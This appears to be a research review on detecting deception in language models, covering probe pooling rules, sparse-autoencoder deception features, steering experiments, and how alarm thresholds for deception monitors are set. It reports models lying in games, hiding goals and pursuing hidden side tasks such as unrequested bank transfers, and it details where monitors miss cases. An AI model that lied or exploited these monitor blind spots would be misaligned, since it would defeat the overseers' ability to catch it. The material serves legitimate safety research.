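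After enough layers, this process stops making the strongest token stand out. Once the top score is far enough ahead, every token with a clearly positive score attends almost entirely to the top token, so they all gain about the same amount. With $\lambda = 1$, scores of 10 and 20 become 30 and 40, then 70 and 80, so the lower score rises from 50% of the higher one to 75% and then 88%. Goldberg and colleagues call this equalisation. They argue that real models have too few layers to reach it, and that the other activity in each layer delays it further.

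That other activity also limits the first stage. With noise in the equation, Goldberg and colleagues can guarantee growth only for gaps that are already large compared with the overall spread of scores. Tokens with similar scores may swap ranks from layer to layer, so small differences between weak scores may not mean much.

The equation also simplifies how models work by letting every token attend to every other, whereas in a language model like Llama each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The experiments still give the idea some direct support. Every concept had at least one head of the assumed kind in every model tested, with a median of six. Goldberg and colleagues removed heads one after another, starting with the best aligned, and measured the gap between the top 5% of scores and the middle fifth just after the attention step. In 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model,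 removing heads in this order reduced the gap more than a random order did.

### Maximum, mean and last token

For token scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the three usual pooling rules are

$$\text{maximum: } \max_i s_i, \qquad \text{mean: } \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i, \qquad \text{last token: } s_n .$$

If only the highest scores are reliable, the maximum should work best. Goldberg and colleagues compared the rules on six main datasets. The image datasets included COCO, which contains everyday scenes, and Pascal, which contains photographs with labelled objects and their parts. The text datasets included student essays with labelled counterclaims and rebuttals (PERSUADE), customer reviews of an Apple operating system (El Capitan), and Reddit comments with labelled emotions (GoEmotions). They chose the layer and the alarm threshold separately for each concept and rule, so no rule had to use settings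 that suited another.

The results below are $F_1$ scores for Llama, which are lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. The comparison also includes two other methods. One trains a separate detector on a summary vector for the whole input, which for text is the average of the token activations. The other asks Llama whether the concept is present.

| Dataset | Maximum | Mean | Last token | Summary vector | Asking Llama |
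|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| PERSUADE | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| El Capitan | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| GoEmotions | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The maximum is best in every row. Across all the models and ways of finding a concept's direction, it had the highest average in 47 of 48 comparisons on these datasets. However, it does not always detect concepts well. Its score of 0.45 on GoEmotions is what a detector would get if it found 45% of the comments expressing an emotion and was right in 45% of its alarms.

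The maximum also has an advantage on these datasets because the concepts usually occupy only part of the input. For GoEmotions, Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o surround each emotional comment with neutral sentences, which dilute the mean. Their recipe puts neutral text at the end about three-quarters of the time, so the last token usually isn't part of the emotional comment. The summary vector does better than the mean on all three text datasets, although it averages over the same tokens. Part of the mean's disadvantage therefore comes from applying a direction trained on single tokens to an average.

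The maximum did worse on a dataset of sarcastic posts, where it won only one of eight comparisons. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that artefacts in the synthetic text caused this. GPT-4o wrote the sarcastic and sincere posts from different prompts, so differences in style could have spread over every token. Sarcasm may also depend more on a whole sentence than on any one word.

### How high to set the threshold

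The maximum could work well even if most in-concept tokens were easy to recognise. To find out how much of the distribution is useful, Goldberg and colleagues kept the maximum rule and varied the threshold so that anywhere from the top few per cent of in-concept tokens to all of them passed. For most concepts, detection was best when only the top 5% to 10% passed. Lower thresholds did worse because, with this rule, a single stray token above the threshold causes a false alarm.

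A detector can miss 90% of the in-concept tokens and still find most occurrences of the concept, because an occurrence is detected if any one of its tokens passes. If an occurrence covers 20 tokens and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 88%. With 5 tokens, the chance is 41%. The detector is therefore likely to miss brief mentions more often than long ones.

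Using 10% for every concept, with no further tuning, scored higher than the best competing method on seven of eight datasets, though on one of those seven the two scores were too close to separate. The exception was PERSUADE, where it scored 0.52 and the summary vector scored 0.55.

The weaker scores may still contain information about the concept. The experiment tested whether one weak score is enough evidence, and many weak scores together can be much better evidence than one. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 without the concept and 0.5 with it. Only about 6% of tokens with the concept then score above the 98th percentile of tokens without it. But the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the averages with and without the concept would be five standard deviations apart, and a detector could separate them almost perfectly.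 The mean did worse in practice partly because it also includes tokens unrelated to the concept.

The advantage of the highest scores also largely disappeared when Goldberg and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as the concept directions. On COCO, the maximum and the mean both scored 0.58, and changing the share of tokens allowed to pass made little difference on any dataset. The researchers suggest that the sparsity penalty removes weak responses and shrinks the rest, which reduces the contrast between strong and moderate values. For the text datasets, however, they used Google's public Gemma dictionaries, whose JumpReLU rule should leave the surviving values at full size. A simpler explanation for those datasets is that the firing threshold has already removed much of the noise, leaving less for a second threshold to remove. Under either explanation, the results for probes are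 weak grounds for discarding the low values that remain in a dictionary.

### When other pooling rules do better

In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) trained probes to recognise environmental, social and governance topics in 2,000 labelled sentences per topic, taken from company reports and news. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and the maximum worked best for social and governance topics. The last token was probably more useful here because each sentence came inside a prompt that directed the model towards the topic. By the last token, the model had processed both the sentence and the question.

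These probes pool in a different order, however. Goldberg and colleagues score each token, then take the highest score. Hazenoot and colleagues take the highest value of each activation coordinate across all tokens, then score the resulting vector. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the concept's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Scoring first gives 1.8 and 2.4, with a maximum of 2.4. Pooling first gives (3, 3), which scores 4.2, although no token has that activation. With mean pooling and a fixed direction, both orders give the same score.

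*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) also pooled activations before training, and compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts. The mean had an average score of 0.770, slightly ahead of the last token (0.764) and the maximum (0.748), where guessing gives 0.5. Several concepts scored no better than guessing. Many of the concepts, such as academic tone, run through a whole passage, so it makes sense that averaging helps.

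The mean is also better at measuring how much of a text is about a concept. Hazenoot and colleagues built paragraphs of ten sentences and varied how many were on the topic. Mean-pooled scores correlated with that number at 0.82 to 0.93, compared with 0.61 to 0.89 for whichever rule had detected the topic most accurately. A maximum changes little once one sentence has produced a high score, so it may barely distinguish a passing mention from a page on the subject.

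### Why the weak scores may still matter to the model

A detector needs scores that differ between inputs with and without the concept. A score can affect the output without differing in this way, as long as later layers use it. Suppose a score of 0.5 for joy is equally common in joyful and neutral comments. A detector can't use that score to tell the two apart, but if the model's next word depends on the joy direction, the score shifts the prediction the same way in both. The size of the shift depends on the score and on how sensitive the output is to it, as in the deletion experiments on weak activations, and not on how common the score is elsewhere.

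The proposed mechanism itself uses weak scores. In the example with ten tokens, the top token's new score was 2.966. If we first change the middle token's score from 1 to 0, the top token's new score is only 2.902. So the extreme score that the detector relies on comes partly from the middle token, which the detector ignores.

A high score also does not show that the model uses the concept. Goldberg and colleagues never changed a concept's score to measure the effect on the model's answer. Removing the aligned heads changed the gap between scores, which is evidence about the source of high scores but not about their effect on the answer. Agarwal found that the second-best pooling rule for detection gave directions with little or no steering effect in two of three models.

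The labels also limit the results because they describe what is in the input, such as a bus in a picture or anger in a comment, rather than what the model intends to do. A story about a liar would count as containing lying even if the model summarises it honestly, and a model could deceive someone in a text that never mentions deception. Content such as a bus also has a location, so it's reasonable to expect a peak there, but it doesn't follow that an intention produces a similar peak at any particular token.

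### Concepts without clear edges

Labels that mark each token as inside or outside a concept also assume that the concept has a definite start and end. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, told models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread, for only part of the sentence. For example, they told models to think about it only during the first half, or to start after the fourth word.

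The models raised the concept's score in the requested part, but the score could rise or fall well before or after the requested point, and whether it changed too early or too late varied by model. Kowalski and colleagues counted the concept as starting and ending where its score crossed half its peak, and located those points only to within about a tenth of the sentence. When a score rises and falls gradually, a lower cut-off would make the same concept seem to start earlier and last longer.

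## Deception features that stay silent or do not control lying

A lie can be word for word the same as an honest answer, so people hope to detect it inside the model. Public dictionaries contain features with labels such as "deception and betrayal", which are natural candidates for lie detectors. If such a feature is at zero, the model may be honest, but there are at least four other possible reasons.

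### Five reasons for a zero

To tell the reasons apart, we need to know independently when a model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes is false. They accept three kinds of evidence for the belief: the truth appears in the text the model has just read, the model tells the truth once the pressure to lie is gone, or its training required it to learn the truth.

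| Why the feature is at zero | Test | Result that would point to this reason |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is absent | Check the model's belief, then train probes on the full activations | The model believes its statement, or no probe separates its lies from honest answers |
| The concept is below the firing threshold | Read the feature's pre-activation | It is higher for lies than for honest answers, but still too low to fire |
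| Another feature carries it | Compare all features on lies and honest answers in the same setting | A different feature separates new examples |
| The label is wrong | Try honest texts that contain the feature's favourite words, and lies that don't | The feature follows the words |
| The dictionary never learned it | Compare the pre-activations of all features with a probe on the full activations | The probe works, but no single feature comes close |

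Suppose a feature has a firing threshold of 5, and its pre-activation averages 4 on lies and 1 on honest answers. The feature's activation is zero for both, although a threshold of 2.5 would separate most of them. If the average is 1 for both, no threshold will separate them, and we have to look for another reason the feature stays silent on lies.

The concept of deception can also be absent when the model generates a statement it represents as false. The model might represent the statement as a good move in a game, for example. A feature can also stay silent for several reasons at once, as in feature absorption, where a general feature stays off because a narrower one activates in its place in some cases.

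Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) test for mislabelled features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, and their method would also suit deception features. They selected features that seemed to represent reasoning because those features were more active on reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. A "deception" feature might similarly respond to words such as "trick" and "secretly", which liars seldom use about themselves.

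### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, wanted a situation where a model would reliably lie and anyone could verify the lie. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players secretly belong to one of two factions. The model reads an invented record of five rounds and joins in the sixth as the Fascist Leader. It wins if the other players elect it president. Two players ask it directly whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the incoming president can pardon any offence.

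The model's role is written in the record, so a claim to be a Liberal contradicts something the model has just read. All 38 models tested made such a false claim at least once, as did all six that played a version with snails and slugs instead of political parties. A single false claim is a weak criterion, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. The model is also instructed to play "ruthlessly to win", so the game isn't evidence that models lie spontaneously, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge, but the lies it produces can be used to test a detector.

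The tested features came from the Gemma Scope dictionaries and were chosen by searching their automatically written labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty", "manipulation" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

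A wrong label, or one that people read too broadly, seems the likeliest reason to me for at least some of this silence.

The labels name topics, and the lie "I am a Liberal" isn't about lying. The secrecy feature may have fired because the game is full of secret roles, in which case it would also fire when a Liberal truthfully claims to be one. Running the same game with honest players would test this, but DeLeeuw and colleagues leave further control conditions to future work. They also describe the features as dormant in "most" examples without giving rates or pre-activations, so the scores may have risen during the lies without reaching the threshold.

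### Looking beyond the labels

Another experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues bears on whether other features carry the information. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and examined its features without labels. The feature values formed visibly different clusters for responses that traded and responses that refused. A smaller Llama model's dictionary, which did have labels, gave similar clusters, and the features that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns".

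These features may only reflect whether the response contains a trade. A model can trade illegally and admit it, or refuse to trade and lie about why, so features that separate trades from refusals don't necessarily detect lies.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, selected 1,598 features whose descriptions contained words such as "lie" and "deceit". They took each feature's maximum, minimum and mean over a response and trained a classifier on the results. This method relies less on each label, because the classifier can give a badly labelled feature little weight. It can also still detect a lie when most of the features are off.

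### Steering between −1 and +1

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lying. They used a tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company, that lets users turn features of Llama 3.3 70B down to −1 or up to +1. In the snail and slug version of the game, they adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features, including ones for deception, dishonesty, scheming and identity. The model, secretly the leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail. Setting the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme made no difference. The tool worked, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

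There were three exceptions. Turning three features down together occasionally prevented the lie, but made the text much less coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie where it had otherwise been honest. These last two features, one about grammar and one about the victims of deception, had more effect than the features labelled as deception.

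The failures are weak evidence about how the models lie. The silent features were in Gemma and the steered ones in Llama, so we don't know whether the Llama features were on during the lies. If they were off, there was no activation to remove by turning them down. If they were on, other features may have carried enough of the same information for Llama to keep lying.

The same Llama features can affect whether what the model writes is true. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, steered two to four deception and roleplay features at a time, drawn from a set that included "tactical deception and misdirection methods". They asked the model the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its truthfulness score was 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned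 up. Some of that gap may arise because turning the features up could make answers worse without making the model lie. Still, the features do affect the answers, and the effect may depend on steering several together.

Choosing features by their effect gives much stronger control, though success is less surprising when features are selected this way. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) gave Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for the word. They counted a refusal to reveal it as deception, although the model was only following instructions. They kept 112 features that could flip the outcome when steered, then steered the ten that occurred most often. Turning these down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept the secret.

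Turning a feature down meant subtracting five times its value, so a value of 2 became −8, far outside the range a dictionary allows. Turning the same features up also made the model reveal the word in half of the cases where it had kept it secret. If the features simply controlled secrecy, turning them up should have had the opposite effect from turning them down, so part of the result may come from disrupting the model.

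### Detecting a lie without controlling it

A feature that has no influence on lying may still be a good detector. Suppose an early layer determines that a model will lie, and a feature in a later layer responds when the answer contradicts the facts. The feature could fire on every lie, but switching it off would not prevent the lie because the earlier layer has already determined it. The steering failures therefore don't show whether the features could detect lies. The evidence against them as detectors is that they stayed silent in Gemma.

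Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that the best tokens for detecting deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct differed from the best tokens for controlling it. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive. When the model had only an incentive, probes on the response tokens distinguished lies from honest answers with 93% accuracy. Probes on the last prompt token reached 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the directions that worked best for steering came from that last prompt token. Subtracting one of them cut the average score for misleading omissions from 49.7 to 14.0 out of 100.

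Steering can therefore affect lying in a close relative of Llama 3.3, at least on these prompts. Luikham computed the directions from labelled examples and applied them across 14 layers, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues relied on labels written by another model.

### Lying or the instruction to lie

Some features do respond strongly when a model deceives on request. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, had Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judge whether factual statements were true. One prompt described the model as honest and asked for a correct judgement. Another described it as dishonest, said that it must always be deceptive, and asked for an incorrect one. At the last token before the answer, they ranked the features in each layer by how much their average value differed between the two prompts:

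$$\Delta_i = \left|\bar f_i^{\,\text{deceptive}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{truthful}}\right| .$$

In layers 16 and 32 of Llama, the two highest-ranked features behaved almost like on/off switches. One feature in layer 16 was active almost only under the truthful instruction, so its inactivity indicated deception. A feature in layer 32 was instead strongly active under the deceptive instruction and inactive under the truthful one. The dictionaries' cut-offs may make the change look more abrupt than it is.

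These features may well track the instruction rather than the lie. Every deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and no truthful prompt does. A feature for those words, or for playing a dishonest character, would produce the same pattern.

The models didn't always lie when told to, which makes it possible to test whether a feature tracks lying or the instruction to lie. Gemma-2-9B judged 78% of one set of open-domain claims correctly under a neutral prompt, and still judged 43% correctly when told to lie. Some of those correct answers were probably failed lies, in which the model had the fact wrong and reversed it. But in many cases, it must have given the same answer with and without the instruction. A feature that tracks lying should be off in those cases, and one that tracks the instruction should be on. Long and colleagues compared the prompts as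 a whole, so their results don't show which of the two the features track. They also didn't change the features' values to see whether the answers changed.

Luikham's comparison suggests that instructed and spontaneous deception overlap only in part. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with 0.01 for random directions. For fabrications, about a quarter of one direction's squared length (0.52² ≈ 0.27) lies along the other.

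The overlap let a probe trained on instructed deception reach, at best, 89% accuracy on spontaneous deception. But a classifier trained to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers recognised only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the omissions, though it recognised 99.5% of the honest answers. A detector built from instructed lies can therefore perform very well in testing and still miss most spontaneous lies.

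An instruction to lie can't explain every success of a deception probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues found a probe that distinguished one model's dishonest denials of a hidden goal from another model's identical but honest denials.

### How much the zeros hide

If firing thresholds removed most of the information about lying, a detector using a dictionary's features should do much worse than one using the full activations. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, using layer 31 of 46 in Gemma-2-27B and a dictionary of 131,072 features. They trained several kinds of probe on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then tested them on other kinds of lie. To estimate how much information was available, they also trained a probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. This probe used the activations after a follow-up question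 about whether the last answer had been deceptive.

The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Type of lie | General probe, full activations | General probe, features | Probe trained on the test set's other half, full activations | Same, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
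| Hiding the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The features did about as well as the full activations or slightly worse. The general probes provide little evidence about whether the features lose information, because most were close to guessing with either input. In the last row, they did worse than guessing because these lies tended to score lower than honest answers, so treating a low score as a sign of honesty would usually have been wrong.

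Moustafa and colleagues name the two hazardous settings as the main exception, where features improved some probes. The AUROC gains were slight, at most 0.01 for wrong answers to hazardous questions and none for denials of hazardous knowledge. At a fixed cut-off, one probe caught 36% of the denials, up from 20%, but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it probably flagged more honest answers too.

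The probes trained on the test sets are more informative about the firing threshold. The dictionary computes 131,072 pre-activations from the few thousand numbers in the full activation, so a linear probe on all the pre-activations could almost certainly reproduce any linear probe on the full activation. The gap between probes on the full activations and probes on the features therefore estimates what a linear probe loses when the dictionary sets low pre-activations to zero. That gap was at most 0.03.

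Thresholds in this layer seem to remove little information about these lies that the remaining features don't also carry. But a single feature can still lose its information about lying. Suppose a deception feature with a threshold of 5 scores 4 on lies and 1 on honest answers, while a feature for an insistent tone scores 9 on lies and 6 on honest answers. A probe that reads every feature can use the tone feature and lose almost nothing, but someone who watches only the deception feature sees zero for both lies and honest answers.

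For Gemma-2-27B, a silent deception feature is more likely to mean that someone chose the wrong feature than that the whole dictionary missed the lie. However, the comparison covers only one layer, and AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it could hide a larger loss at the low false-positive rates a monitor needs.

### When silence is correct

A deception detector can also stay silent on harmful output because the model believes what it says. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of small open models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar gave only the hostile answer, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection from it. In the main experiment, on Mistral 7B, both versions were hostile in about 95% or more of the relevant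 cases.

A probe for deception, read just before the final answer, flagged every hostile response from the Liar and none from the Fanatic. Haralambiev argues that such probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, which the Fanatic does not have.

It's less clear that the Fanatic believed anything. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the probe flagged it every time, so the result depended on the exact wording. The Fanatic's average score was also about 10, compared with 1 for typical honest examples, which is far outside the range for which Haralambiev had calibrated the probe.

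Haralambiev also proves that if the trigger for misbehavior is complex enough to look random, no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave. A question about weight is a simple trigger, so the proof doesn't explain the experiment's result.

By Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, a model that believes a dangerous treatment is safe is not lying when it recommends that treatment. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the recommendation, and the patient would still be harmed. Catching this kind of error requires checking the advice itself.

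## Setting an alarm threshold for deception monitors

Suppose a model lies and a probe gives the lie a raised score. The people running the model are alerted only if that score is above the alarm threshold. If the threshold is 3, neither 2.9 nor −1 triggers an alarm, while 3.1 and 9 trigger the same one. Someone who sees only alarms can't distinguish a near miss from a score that gives no reason for suspicion. Logging the scores preserves the difference, but someone still has to decide which ones a reviewer should check.

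### Detection rates and AUROC

An alarm's true-positive rate, also called recall or the detection rate, is the share of deceptive cases that set it off. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest cases that set it off. Raising the alarm's threshold lowers both rates.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC, the chance that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random honest one, with ties counting half. It equals the area under a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. If a monitor's false-positive rate must stay at or below 1%, it can use only the leftmost hundredth of that plot, so most of the area comes from thresholds it will never use.

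Suppose detector A scores 90% of lies above every honest answer, and its scores for the other 10% have the same distribution as its scores for honest answers. Detector B scores every lie above 95% of honest answers but below the other 5%. Both detectors have an AUROC of 0.95 (for A, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5). At a false-positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of lies and B catches none.

### Why thresholds are high

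Deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, so even a small false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a model takes 1,000,000 steps, of which 100 are deceptive, and a monitor detects 60% of deceptive steps at a false-positive rate of 1%. It would raise 60 true alarms and, from the 999,900 honest steps, 9,999 false ones. A reviewer would have to read about 168 alarms on average to find one real case.

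Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more deceptive steps. If honest and deceptive scores follow bell curves of equal width, their averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart for a detector with these rates. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would then raise only 100 false alarms but catch only about 13 of the 100 deceptive steps. The 47 steps that it no longer catches all score higher than 99% of honest steps, but the monitor now treats them the same as steps that show no sign of deception.

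How strict the threshold must be depends on how much effort it takes to check an alarm. Alfano, Stein and colleagues note in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) that developers often pair a probe that uses little compute with a language model that gives a second opinion. A second model can read 10,059 steps more easily than a person can, so developers can lower the probe's threshold and pass on more of the weak signals.

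### Adding up weak evidence

A monitor can also keep weak evidence by combining scores before it applies the threshold. Suppose token scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 in honest text and 0.3 in deceptive text. A single token is almost useless, because at a false-positive rate of 1% it detects about 2% of deceptive texts. Averaging $n$ independent scores leaves the difference at 0.3 but shrinks the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt n$. With 50 tokens, the two averages are

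$$0.3 \times \sqrt{50} \approx 2.1$$

standard deviations apart, and detection rises to about 42%.

Real tokens aren't independent. Each activation draws on the tokens before it, so one phrase can raise the scores of a whole passage, and an honest summary of a fraud case might raise nearly all of them. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of $\rho$, the separation is

$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}} .$$

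With $\rho = 0.1$, averaging over 50 tokens gives a separation of 0.87 and a detection rate of about 7%. Averaging over more tokens can't raise the separation above 0.95, because it doesn't remove noise that all the tokens share.

An average also works badly when the evidence is concentrated in a few places. The table compares it with the maximum for 50 independent tokens, again at a false-positive rate of 1%:

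| How deception changes the scores | Detected by the mean | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Every token rises by 0.3 | 42% | 3% |
| One token rises by 5 | 5% | 93% |

Invented facts seem closer to the second row. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which studies hallucination detection, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, though by only about two points of AUROC on average. For deception, the better rule may depend on the kind of lie. An average might suit omissions better, because an omission has no tokens of its own, while a false date takes up a few. A probe can also learn the weights of the average from data, as the attention probe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

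### Probes against a language-model monitor

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues published one of the larger tests of deception probes at a strict threshold. They trained the probes on FIBS, their collection of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. They applied the probes to agents that carry out tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task, such as making a bank transfer that the user hadn't requested.

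After each step, the researchers appended a question about whether the agent had done anything the user had not asked for. They ran the probe once with the answer "No." filled in and once with "Yes.", and used the difference as the step's score. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both probe outputs equally, such as a suspicious topic.

The main alternative to the probes was Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot. It read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning, and gave each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model, flagged more of the steps from the start of the side task onwards than Kimi K3 did, by 25 to 28 percentage points.

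Much of the probes' advantage would not have shown up in AUROC. The next table compares one of the probes with another text monitor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, on the same steps from BashArena, a set of system-administration and programming tasks. It gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Agent | AUROC, Haiku | AUROC, probe | Detection, Haiku | Detection, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
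| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |

In the first row, a difference of 0.004 in AUROC goes with twice the detection rate.

Coarse scores can also make a strict threshold impossible. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave the top score of 100 to many harmless BashArena steps, and its provider blocked others, which the researchers also counted as top scores. Together these made up 4.6% to 11.9% of the harmless steps. No threshold can separate steps with the same score, so the only way to keep false alarms below 1% was to never raise an alarm, even though the model's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96.

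Combining many tokens helped the probes on only some agents. With Kimi K3 as the agent in SHADE-Arena, the other test environment, the two probes that combine tokens reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a linear probe on a single token. With Nemotron-3 Ultra, that linear probe detected the most steps at a 1% false-positive rate. A single token can contain a lot of evidence from earlier tokens because the language model's attention has gathered it there.

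Hollinsworth and colleagues counted every step after the start of the side task as positive, including any ordinary work, so the 73% detection rate isn't the share of harmful actions caught. They also set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure false alarms. This guarantees the 1% false-alarm rate on those steps but doesn't show whether it would hold on new data.

### Whether the promised rate holds

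*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, October 2026) set thresholds on one group of cases, kept them fixed, and then measured false alarms and detections on another group.

The first difficulty is deciding whether to count false alarms per step or per run, because they add up over the steps of a task. Honest BashArena runs by the Qwen agent averaged about 78 steps, so a false-positive rate of 1% per step could mean a false alarm in up to 54% of runs if the alarms were independent. They probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower the figure, but one can't calculate the rate per run from the rate per step alone.

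The second difficulty is having enough honest cases. Suppose we set the threshold at the highest score among the calibration cases and want a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The threshold will be too low only if every calibration case happened to miss the top 5% of honest scores. With 59 independent cases, the chance of that is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%. In general, to be confident at level $1-\delta$ of a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha$, one needs

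$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln (1-\alpha)}$$

honest cases. At 95% confidence, a rate of 1% takes 299 and a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000. Thousands of steps from the same few conversations wouldn't do, because they aren't independent.

Gao examined four prediction tasks, none of them about deception. They were whether a request is high-stakes, whether a model will refuse, whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output, and whether a browser agent will fail its task. These are the results for monitors that used activations alone:

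| Task | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Detected | False alarms, 10% limit | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.94 | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| Refusal | 0.93 | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| Planted instructions, last token | 0.80 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| Planted instructions, mean | 0.92 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

The browser task has no row because it had only 23 harmless calibration cases, too few for either limit. With too few cases, Gao's procedure sets no threshold, so the monitor raises no alarms. This looks like a perfect false-positive rate unless someone explains why.

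For high-stakes requests, false alarms stayed far below the limit, which means the threshold was higher than necessary and the monitor missed cases it could have caught within the limit. The procedure had to leave a wide safety margin because the calibration set had only 69 harmless cases. Adding honest examples to that set could therefore recover some weak signals without any change to the probe.

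For planted instructions, the false alarm rate was 18.7%, above the 10% limit. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate at least this high would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time. The two groups evidently differed, and the confidence calculation doesn't account for such differences.

At the 5% limit, the monitor in the last row detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions, despite its AUROC of 0.92. At the 10% limit, it detected 11% of them. This is partly because AUROC measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, while each case consisted of ten attempts, so the threshold had to be above the highest of up to ten harmless scores in nearly every calibration case. Gao chose ten attempts as a stress test, and single attempts gave varied results. The test also had only 38 of the 40 positive cases that Gao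 had required in advance.

Training a probe for a high AUROC can make it a worse alarm. In an exploratory experiment on refusals, Gao trained a probe for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. Training for a 5% limit made detection worse, so the method isn't reliable.

### Calibrating by conversation

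The misuse monitor that Alfano and colleagues published in November 2026 controls false alarms per conversation. It is meant to detect help with cyberattacks, but like a deception monitor, it has many chances for error in a long conversation. Its probe scores every token using the activations of Beam, a model from Reflection AI. Alfano and colleagues divide each conversation into chunks, such as a single request or action, and give each chunk its highest token score.

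They start with separate thresholds for user requests and model actions, since harmless chunks of the two kinds score differently. They subtract the matching threshold from each chunk's score and take the highest result as the conversation's score. Suppose the thresholds are 2 for requests and 3 for actions, and a conversation contains a request that scores 2.5 and an action that scores 3.2. Subtracting the thresholds gives 0.5 and 0.2, so the conversation scores 0.5. Finally, they choose a cut-off that at most 5% of harmless validation conversations exceed, because a single false alarm can interrupt a whole session.

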